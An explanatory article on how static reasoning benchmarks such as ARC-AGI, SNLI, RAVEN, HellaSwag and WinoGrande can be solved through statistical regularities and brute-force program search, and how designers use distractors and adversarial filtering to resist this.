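# How static reasoning tests are gamed by statistical regularities and brute-force search

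## Static reasoning tests and two ways to score without reasoning

A static reasoning test is a fixed set of problems in which the solver sees each problem whole at the start and the examiner marks only the final answer. Multiple-choice exams are static tests, as are most of the benchmarks researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These tests are attractive because every system faces the same problems, other laboratories can repeat the measurement, and each further run costs little. However, the mark does not show how the solver reached its answers, so a system that found an easier way to the right answers scores as well as one that worked them out.

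Systems have repeatedly scored on these tests in two ways that are easier than reasoning. One is to learn which answers or kinds of rule the people who write the problems tend to favour. The other, possible where a problem lets the solver check a guess, is to try enormous numbers of candidate rules until one fits. Designers have responded with harder problems, and much of that contest has concerned ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began in 2019. Scores on its two static generations are now very high. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported a winning score of 91.25% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 that December. How much general reasoning these scores reflect depends on how the systems obtained them.

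### What an ARC puzzle looks like

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a puzzle with the file name 7fe24cdd as an example. The puzzle shows the solver three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the second grid is twice as wide and twice as tall as the first and contains four copies of it. The top-left copy is unchanged. Going clockwise from there, each copy is rotated 90 degrees clockwise from the one before. The solver then sees the first grid of a fourth pair and has to build the second.

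Each complete pair is a demonstration pair, and the grid without a partner is the test input. The solver is not told the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) specifies at least two demonstration pairs and typically three, grids of at most 30 rows by 30 columns, and ten possible values per cell, which people usually view as colours. The solver must choose the height and width of the answer as well as every cell in it, and a single wrong cell means failure. It has two attempts at each test input. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the format, allowed three, to cover slight ambiguities and slips in filling in the grid.

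The puzzles draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry that children acquire very early. They require no language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The organisers publish some puzzles for practice and hold others back. Private puzzles never leave the organisers' control, but semi-private ones have gone to commercial models through the models' interfaces, so they may have leaked.

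### Why Chollet distrusted skill

When a person plays chess well, it is fair to infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired its skill another way. Chollet argued that developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or training data. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ-test item and writes it into a program, the program's skill comes from prior knowledge, and its correct answer reflects only the engineer's intelligence.

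Chollet illustrated how far data alone can go with a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one and returns its action. With a dense enough sample of situations, the table could play any video game for which developers can generate unlimited practice data. More data would raise its score without improving its ability to handle situations unlike the stored ones, because that ability depends only on the matching function.

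Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. A test of intelligence has to control for prior knowledge, practice, and how much its problems differ from those the solver has already seen. Chollet tried to do this with ARC, which lists the knowledge it assumes, gives a handful of examples per puzzle, and uses a different rule each time.

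Not everyone accepts the definition as complete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built around one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. The worry has some force, because an ARC score measures skill by counting solved puzzles, and it is evidence of efficiency only if nobody could prepare for them. Chollet's 2019 paper warns that ARC's 1,000 puzzles might overlap in their concepts and so be open to unintelligent shortcuts, and it proposes public competitions partly to reveal any such shortcuts.

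### Regularities, search and memorisation

A statistical regularity is a pattern, left by the way people made a test, that predicts answers without the reasoning they wanted to measure. A shortcut is a rule that uses such a pattern, so it gives right answers on the test but fails once the pattern is gone. In a multiple-choice test, the pattern may be in the wording of the correct options. In grid puzzles, it is in the transformation types (families of rules such as mirroring, cropping or letting objects fall), which recur even though no two puzzles are the same. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes an early solver that only cropped. For each puzzle, it trained a small classifier to predict which rectangle to cut out, and it solved 7% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its developers had never seen those puzzles and needed only to expect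 that some would require cropping.

Program search starts from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made of basic operations called primitives, such as "rotate", "mirror" or "keep the largest object". The computer combines primitives into candidate programs, runs each on the demonstration inputs, and keeps those that reproduce every demonstration output. The search is brute-force when little guides the order in which it tries the candidates. Chollet's 2019 paper sketched this method as a possible solver, the search programs of 2020 followed it, and later systems generated candidates by repeatedly sampling from language models. Program search also relies partly on regularities, because whoever picks the primitives is guessing which transformations the puzzles will use.

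ARC-AGI-1 proved vulnerable to both statistical shortcuts and brute-force search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, lists regularities in transformation types among the benchmark's weaknesses, along with limited compositional depth, the number of rule steps a solver must combine. Most of the puzzles need one or two steps, which leaves them exposed to brute force.

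Keeping a test secret prevents a system from memorising its answers. Secrecy does much less against a system that has learned which transformations recur, or one that searches for a new program for each puzzle, because both can succeed on puzzles that no outsider has seen. Chollet and colleagues make a similar distinction in their report on the 2025 competition. They write that private puzzles prevent a model from memorising exact examples, but that a model trained on plenty of public puzzles can still "overfit" to private ones that resemble them too closely.

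Private puzzles also become less secret the more they are used. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four competitions disclosed some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. Each score revealed a little about the puzzles, and contestants could use that information to adjust their programs without seeing an answer.

### The demonstration pairs as a free checker

Search works on ARC because the demonstration pairs include the correct outputs. The computer runs each candidate program on the demonstration inputs, one pair at a time, and rejects the program if any cell of its output differs from the known answer. These checks happen before the solver submits anything, so it can reject a million programs without using either of its two attempts.

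In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) made this feature central to their criticism of ARC. They argue that every ARC puzzle requires selecting and combining operations from a small, finite set, and that every puzzle allows unlimited trials. They grant that trying large numbers of solutions also works in mathematics, but many practical problems allow only one or a few attempts. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. ARC solvers also don't have to decide how to represent the problem, a step Pfister and Jud consider the harder part of solving most problems.

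But they overstate the power of the checker by treating a rule as correct if and only if it reproduces every demonstration pair. A miniature puzzle in the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, an introduction to the format by ARC Prize, which runs the competition, shows the gap between reproducing the pairs and being correct. Its grids have two rows and two columns, and 0 stands for an empty cell.

| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output |
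|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Pair 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Pair 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | 8 8 / 8 8 |

The evident rule is to fill the grid with its one non-zero number. But a program that fills the grid with the largest number in the left column also reproduces all three demonstration outputs, because the non-zero number is in the left column of all three inputs. In the test input, the left column holds only zeros, so the program returns four zeros instead of the correct four eights.

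Such coincidental fits become more common as the language grows richer. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) ran five program-writing tools on 180 software verification problems, using six increasingly rich languages. With richer languages, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with a poorer one. Much of this was because there were more programs to try. But the richer languages also contained more "spurious" programs, which matched the examples so far but were wrong in general. On one problem, a tool needed 19 rounds of proposal and correction with a simple language and 88 with the richest. An oracle gave these tools a new counterexample after each wrong program, whereas an ARC solver has only the example pairs it started with.

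When several programs fit the demonstrations, a common policy is to choose the shortest, on the principle that simple explanations are more often right. This works in the miniature puzzle, where "the largest number in the grid" is a shorter description than "the largest number in the left column". Chollet doubted that it would be enough in general. Suppose every demonstration contained horizontal lines. A program that always draws horizontally would be simpler than one that first works out the direction, but it would fail on a test input with vertical lines. *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) reports a similar case, in which programs that fitted two horizontal-line pairs could not solve the vertical test.

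### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a DSL has b primitives, each of which takes a grid and returns a grid. A program that applies d of them in a row has b options at each step, so there are b^d chains of depth d. A realistic value for b is 150, since the best search program of 2020 had 142 such functions by Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's count. The times below assume, for illustration, a computer that tests 10,000 chains a second.

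| Depth | Chains with 150 primitives | Time at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | under a second |
| 2 | 22,500 | about 2 seconds |
| 3 | 3,375,000 | about 6 minutes |
| 4 | 506,250,000 | about 14 hours |
| 5 | 75,937,500,000 | about 88 days |

Each added step multiplies the work by 150, a pattern of growth known as combinatorial explosion. An ordinary computer can still easily search programs of up to three steps, so a benchmark whose rules mostly take one or two steps is well within reach. Searching through short programs is far more feasible than guessing the answer grid directly, because a full-sized grid of 900 cells in ten colours has 10^900 possible fillings.

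The formula counts chains, but there are fewer distinct rules because different chains can have the same effect. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice, for instance, leaves it unchanged. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated 89,600 differently written candidate programs for ARC-style puzzles and ran them on a fixed set of inputs. They rejected about 35,000 because they behaved like another candidate, either exactly or after allowing for rotations and reflections of the grids. Detecting such duplicates early saves a lot of work, and guiding the search saves more. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a 2026 program that has no neural network and guides its search with hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder generation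 of the test, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

Search, guided or not, cannot find a rule that the primitives cannot express. Rotations and reflections only move cells, so no chain of them turns a red cell blue. The developer can add a recolouring primitive, and then another for the next missing operation, but each addition enlarges the search. Going from 150 primitives to 300 makes the search eight times as large at depth three and sixteen times as large at depth four. If Padhi and colleagues' finding carries over to grids, adding primitives also lets in more programs that fit by coincidence.

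### Three kinds of distractor

Besides adding steps, designers defend a test with distractors, material that leads a shortcut to a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, a distractor is a wrong option plausible enough that a solver cannot pick out the right one by its wording. In a word problem, it is an irrelevant fact, such as a number the calculation does not need, which misleads a system that has learned to combine every number it is given. Both defend against the use of statistical regularities. In a grid puzzle, a distractor is a false rule that almost fits, and it mainly defends against program search. Vahdati and colleagues count such plausible but wrong solutions among the features that make ARC-AGI-2 resistant to brute force.

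False rules of this kind are easy to find, because people mistake them for the right ones. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* reconstructs the programs behind three wrong human answers to 7fe24cdd, the puzzle with the four rotated copies. One program made four copies without rotating them, another reflected the copies, and the last applied the right rule to only part of the input. Reflection is especially close to the right rule, because if a square input is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right, reflecting the copies across and down gives the same output as rotating them. If a puzzle's demonstrations had only such inputs, they would fit both rules.

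A designer who uses a near-miss rule has to trade fairness against resistance to search. If the false rule fits all the demonstration pairs and fails only on the test input, a search that stops at its first fit will submit a wrong grid. But a careful person may well do the same, so the puzzle is arguably unfair. If the pairs rule out the false rule, the puzzle is fair, but they also give the search a more reliable way to check its candidate rules.

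Nguyen and Trinh took a fairer approach with their generated puzzles, each of which has five demonstration pairs and one test pair. They accepted a puzzle only if up to eight of the most similar rules, and every rule that differed in a single element of the program, gave wrong outputs on at least two of the six pairs. Each of these rules therefore conflicts with at least one demonstration. They also ran 12 simple shortcut solvers on every puzzle, including one that returns the input unchanged and another that copies a demonstration output, and discarded any puzzle that a solver got right. These checks exclude crude shortcuts, but they do not by themselves stop a program search that has the right primitives and enough time. A designer still has to rely on depth to resist that kind of search.

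## 2018 to 2021: picking the right option without reading the question

A partial-input baseline measures how well a model can score on a test without the reasoning the test is meant to require. The experimenter deletes a part of every problem that the solver should need, such as the question, trains a model to predict the answers from the rest, and tests it on new problems with the same part missing. If the answers depend on the deleted part, the model should do no better than chance, which is 25% for four equally likely options. If some answers are more frequent than others, the experimenter instead compares the model's score with the majority-class score, which is the score from always giving the most frequent answer. A score well above that level means the rest of the problem contains a regularity that predicts the answer.

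### Sentence pairs with the first sentence removed

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment) or false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 of these pairs. To make them, researchers showed paid online workers a photograph's caption as the premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. "A man is asleep" might be true of one photograph and false of another, so nobody should be able to label it without the caption.

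In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues deleted the premises and trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 52% to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

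In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six, it did better than always choosing the most common label, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset.

Single words gave many of the answers away. For each word, Poliak and colleagues divided the number of hypotheses that contained it and had a given label by the number that contained it at all. An uninformative word would come out near one third for each label, but many SNLI words came out far higher:

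| Word in the hypothesis | Label it points to | Share with that label | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| asleep | contradiction | 91% | 43 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

These words reflect how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. Most captions describe an activity, and the easiest way to contradict one is to say that the person is sleeping. Cats probably appear because so many of the photographs show dogs. For an entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", and for a neutral sentence they added a reason or detail that the caption left open. Length was also a clue to the label, since entailed hypotheses tended to be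 short and neutral ones long.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns that differ from the workers'.

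A high partial-input score does not always mean a dataset is bad, though. Some hypotheses in Poliak and colleagues' study stated that a participant in an event was sentient. Their model correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", which requires some knowledge of the world, though no inference from the premise.

### RAVEN: the option most like the others

*RAVEN* (2019), by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, introduced a set of 70,000 computer-generated picture puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three array of panels with the last one missing. The shapes in each row follow rules (they may grow, darken or increase in number), and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. No single option looks unusual, whereas one word could be enough to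 guess the answer in SNLI. The regularity in RAVEN appears only when a solver compares the options with each other.

The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct panel, so the correct panel has the most in common with the other options. The method otherwise seems sensible, because a solver who overlooks one rule will find a wrong option that satisfies all the others. Suppose the answer to a small puzzle is a small grey pentagon, and the seven wrong options each change its shape, size or colour. The last column adds up how many of the eight options share each of an option's three values.

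| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | small | grey | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |
| B | pentagon | large | grey | 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 |
| C | pentagon | small | black | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 |
| **D** | **pentagon** | **small** | **grey** | **5 + 6 + 6 = 17** |
| E | circle | small | grey | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |
| F | pentagon | small | white | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 |
| G | triangle | small | grey | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |
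| H | pentagon | medium | grey | 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 |

Five options are pentagons, six are small and six are grey. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute gets a small grey pentagon, option D, without looking at the puzzle. More generally, if an attribute's wrong values all differ from one another, its correct value is the most common unless all seven changes are to that attribute.

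Neural networks learned the shortcut on their own. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu, Ma and colleagues trained networks on the eight options alone. A standard image classifier reached about 72%. CoPINet, which is designed to contrast the options with one another, reached about 94%, slightly more than the 91% it had scored when given the whole puzzle. People who saw the whole puzzle averaged about 84% in the original study. *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN* (2020), by Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, also drew attention to the weakness.

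Hu and colleagues repaired the options with a procedure they called an attribute bisection tree, and named the new version I-RAVEN, for "impartial". The procedure starts from the correct panel and doubles the set three times. With the small grey pentagon, it could run as follows:

1. Keep the pentagon and add a copy with a new shape, a small grey square.
2. Keep both and add a large copy of each, which makes four options.
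3. Keep all four and add a black copy of each, which makes eight.

Half of the final options are now pentagons and half are squares, and size and colour are split equally too. Every option has exactly three others that differ from it in one attribute, three that differ in two, and one that differs in all three. Because this is as true of the correct panel as of any other, counting values cannot single it out. On I-RAVEN, the two networks that saw only the options fell to about 12% and 14%. When CoPINet was given the whole puzzle, its score also fell, from 91% to about 46%, which suggests that much of its earlier score came from comparing options.

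Benny, Pekar and Wolf proposed another repair, RAVEN-FAIR, in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (2021). Their program also starts from the correct panel, but it makes each wrong option by changing one attribute of any option already in the set, so the correct panel is no longer the source of every distractor. The correct panel still tends to be copied most because it is available from the start. If each pick is uniformly random, the program copies it 2.6 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for the first distractor and never for the last. Accuracy from the options alone was under 20%, slightly above chance. The bisection tree is the cleaner solution because it makes the options symmetrical by design.

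### Choosing wrong endings that fool a model

A designer can balance RAVEN's options because a program generates each panel from a short list of attributes. Nobody has such a list for English sentences, so researchers who wanted to remove regularities from language tests used models to find them, a method called adversarial filtering.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, applied it to 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. The solver reads a caption and the start of the next one, and picks the right ending from four. The correct ending comes from the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the filter chose among them in a loop:

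1. Divide the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, replace generated endings that the classifier spots easily with candidates that it finds more convincing.
4. Divide the questions again, train a new classifier, and repeat until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

Human workers then removed gibberish and endings that were as good as the real one. The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%, the chance level. However, its classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and a stronger language model given only the endings still scored about 43%. The best system with full context reached 59.2%, compared with 88% for people.

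The distractors did not stop BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, from scoring above 86%. *HellaSwag*, a follow-up paper by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), investigated why. BERT scored 86.7% with the context and 74.8% with the endings alone. With the context removed and the words of each ending shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had scored with the context and endings intact. The generated endings evidently differed from human ones in their choice of words, and BERT had learned to recognise the difference.

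Using BERT as the filter was not enough to fix SWAG. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because every candidate was too easy to recognise as machine-written. With endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from the how-to website WikiHow. Workers again replaced generated endings that seemed realistic. BERT scored 47.3% on HellaSwag, while people scored 95.6%.

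A version of BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, although both tests require the same kind of judgement and share some source material. If the model had learned from SWAG how everyday events unfold, it should have scored higher.

### Deleting the problems that are too predictable

WinoGrande filtered out whole problems instead of wrong options. It was modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, and changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. This pairing is a safeguard because the words the two sentences share cannot predict the answer, but the word that changes sometimes can. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word "predators" is associated with lions regardless of the rest of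 the sentence.

By 2019, language models had reached about 90% on versions of the challenge. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected a much larger set of twins from online workers and kept the 53,000 problems that passed human checks. They then filtered these with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the problems and discard those problems.
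2. Use it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 embeddings, and let each predict the answers to the problems it did not train on.
4. Give every problem a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete up to 500 of the most predictable problems, provided that they score at least 0.75, and go back to step 3. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 to delete or too few problems remain.

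If 50 classifiers predict a problem's answer and 45 are right, for instance, the problem scores 0.9 and is a candidate for deletion. The reasoning is that a linear classifier is too simple to work out what a pronoun refers to, so it has probably picked up a regularity. In one deleted pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, "because he was very weak" in one sentence and "very strong" in the other. A solver can match the negative word to the less able climber without understanding the sentence. A list of suspicious words would miss this pattern because it depends on how two parts of the sentence relate.

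The filter left 12,282 problems. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words next to the pronoun's position, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing between two options.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues later ran AFLite on SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which allows a direct comparison before and after filtering. AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, so they also trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data.

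| Solver | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only score fell substantially but stayed well above one third, so the filter did not remove every regularity. People also scored about ten points lower. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete problems that are easy for legitimate reasons.

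Separate evidence suggests that filtering removes shortcuts as well as easy problems. The HANS test is designed to catch models that rely on superficial overlap between the two sentences in a problem. On one of its three parts, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on a filtered third of it, and 19.6% after training on a random third. Filtering produced small gains on most other outside tests and none on some.

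### Tests fitted to the model that filtered them

Filtering keeps the problems that are hard for one particular model, which may not be the ones that need the most reasoning. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's score on filtered SNLI varied with the model used as the filter: 78.9% with an older type of network, 71.4% with BERT, and 62.6% with RoBERTa itself.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this by filtering four datasets with 18 different models. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all the models. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But the ranking of the models changed with the filter, and a model's score fell most when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. The filters also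 kept a disproportionate number of problems on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended more on disputable answers.

HellaSwag partly answers the concern that filtering makes problems hard only for the model that did it. BERT did the filtering and still scored highest of the systems tested, so the problems were hard for the others too. Zellers and colleagues also simulated the arrival of a stronger model by filtering the WikiHow questions with a smaller BERT and testing a larger one. The larger model did better, but at 63% it was still far from solving the questions.

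Later models did much better on WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) cites a score of 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4. A high score on a filtered test doesn't show whether the new model reasons better or has found regularities that the old filter missed.

Deletion can also create new regularities. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if a designer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word is left in entailments and neutral sentences, so it now predicts that a sentence isn't a contradiction. WinoGrande has a related problem, because AFLite often deleted one twin and kept the other, which removed the safeguard that the original format was built around. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the problems were left without a twin, while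 *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing a cue across the labels instead of deleting it, which is close to what I-RAVEN does with attribute values.

### Whether a model with the whole problem uses the shortcut

A partial-input baseline is a separate model that sees only part of each problem. Its success proves that the test contains a cue, but a model that sees the whole problem may have learned a better method. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into problems their hypothesis-only classifier got right and problems it got wrong. The best of three systems given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports that conclusion, but the cues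 were absent or misleading in the second group, so the system must have used the premise to score more than twice the chance rate there.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used a more direct test. They took SNLI problems that a shallow or partial-input model had answered correctly and rewrote only the premise, so that the right answer changed. In one problem, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this by having her walk the ox in a green field, and the new premise had her riding it through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would still give the old answer.

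RoBERTa usually gave the new label. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible changes of label, whereas a word-counting model that also saw both sentences scored 16% overall. On the sixth change, from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa scored 42%. The title's "but they don't" is therefore too strong, though the experiment does show that a model trained on flawed data can still use the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets and found that reliance on the shortcut varied between them.

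*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) runs the opposite experiment on models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the agent's steps but leaves the error, and so the right answer, in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue.

More recent models can still use the options alone to help them choose answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models including GPT-5 Mini and Claude-4 Sonnet multiple-choice problems without the questions. Reasoning for longer did not significantly raise their scores. When the models also had the questions, their written reasoning often used the same strategies as when they had only the options.

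A test can also contain exploitable patterns even when models that see only part of each question score at chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together always identified the label, but neither did alone, so a model had to see both sentences to use the code. It could then score 100% without understanding either sentence.

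## 2019 to 2020: ARC-AGI-1 and hand-written program search

Chollet made the 1,000 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 by hand, each with its own rule, whereas RAVEN's were generated by a program. Solvers have no answer options to compare, and each puzzle has only about three demonstration pairs, far too few to train an ordinary neural network from scratch.

Chollet also deliberately left the range of possible puzzles undefined. A puzzle can use any rule that pairs of grids can express and that needs only core knowledge. Anyone preparing for the hidden puzzles has to guess from the published ones what else Chollet might have thought of.

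Chollet published 800 of the puzzles, 400 for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. In 2020, the contest website Kaggle used 100 of the hidden puzzles in a three-month competition that drew 914 teams (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). Teams submitted programs, which Kaggle ran offline under a time limit. Each program could make three guesses at every test input.

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a program now known by that name. It scored 20.6%, which most accounts round to 20% or 21%. According to *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a contestant's account, the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve more than 20 of the 100 puzzles. Icecuber combined a hand-written language of grid operations with a fast search through their combinations, and used no machine learning.

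### How icecuber searched

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that Wind built the language from hand-written solutions to 100 of the harder public puzzles. It has 42 functions in 142 variants, and each function takes a single grid. The function that erases a colour, for example, has one variant for each of the ten colours. Other functions crop or rotate the grid, fill in the inside of a shape, or keep only the object with the most coloured cells.

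For each puzzle, the program goes through the following steps:

1. Convert the colours to a standard form and predict the size of the output grid.
2. Apply each function to all the puzzle's inputs at once, including the test input. The resulting set of grids is a "piece".
3. Apply each function to the new pieces in the same way, until the chains are up to four functions long. If a piece is identical to an earlier one, link to the earlier one and do not explore it again.
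4. Compare every piece with the demonstration outputs. A piece that matches them all is a candidate, and it already contains an answer for the test input.
5. If no piece matches, try to build the outputs by laying several pieces on top of one another.
6. Rank the candidates with a rule of thumb that favours simple ones, and submit the top three.

Dropping duplicates in the third step avoids most of the work. The 142 variants can form about 407 million chains of four functions, but the program stored at most about ten million pieces per puzzle.

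Wind also reduced the work by allowing only functions that take one grid. If a function could combine any two grids, every new piece could pair with every earlier piece, and the possibilities would grow so fast that the search would have to stop after fewer steps. But some puzzles need a combination. If the output shows the original objects with a border around each, one piece may hold the objects and another only the borders, so neither matches the output by itself.

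The fifth step, called the greedy stacker, handles such cases after the search. It picks the piece that best matches the output cells still unexplained, treats that piece's empty cells as transparent, and adds further pieces to reduce the number of wrong cells. The program therefore gets some of the benefit of two-grid functions without searching through them.

Icecuber also tried altered copies of each puzzle, including one with every grid flipped along the diagonal, so that rows became columns. If the language could join two objects with a horizontal line but not a vertical one, the search could still find the rule for a vertical puzzle in the flipped copy, where the lines were horizontal, and then flip its answer back. Wind did not have to write each function twice, and the two flips did not count towards the four-step limit. Changing the colours helped in a similar way.

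### A small puzzle, step by step

A puzzle with grids one row high is enough to show how the search works. Here, 0 is an empty cell, and the rule is to cut out the coloured object and place two copies of it side by side. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* uses a real puzzle with the same two steps as an example.

Suppose the language has only four functions. "Trim" removes empty cells from both ends, "repeat" adds a copy of the grid to its right, "mirror" adds a reversed copy there, and "flip" reverses the grid. The table shows the inputs, all four pieces after one step, and the three new pieces that come from trimming first.

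| Functions applied | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the inputs) | 0 2 3 0 | 0 0 5 0 | 4 6 0 0 |
| Trim | 2 3 | 5 | 4 6 |
| Repeat | 0 2 3 0 0 2 3 0 | 0 0 5 0 0 0 5 0 | 4 6 0 0 4 6 0 0 |
| Mirror | 0 2 3 0 0 3 2 0 | 0 0 5 0 0 5 0 0 | 4 6 0 0 0 0 6 4 |
| Flip | 0 3 2 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 0 0 6 4 |
| **Trim, repeat** | **2 3 2 3** | **5 5** | **4 6 4 6** |
| Trim, mirror | 2 3 3 2 | 5 5 | 4 6 6 4 |
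| Trim, flip | 3 2 | 5 | 6 4 |
| Correct output | 2 3 2 3 | 5 5 | hidden |

No single piece reproduces both demonstration outputs, but the two-step sequence "trim, repeat" does. The program can then submit 4 6 4 6, the grid it has already made for the test input.

There are 16 chains of two functions, but six of them produce grids the program already has. For example, flipping twice restores the inputs, and "flip, trim" gives the same grids as "trim, flip". The program drops these six, so it never extends them into longer chains.

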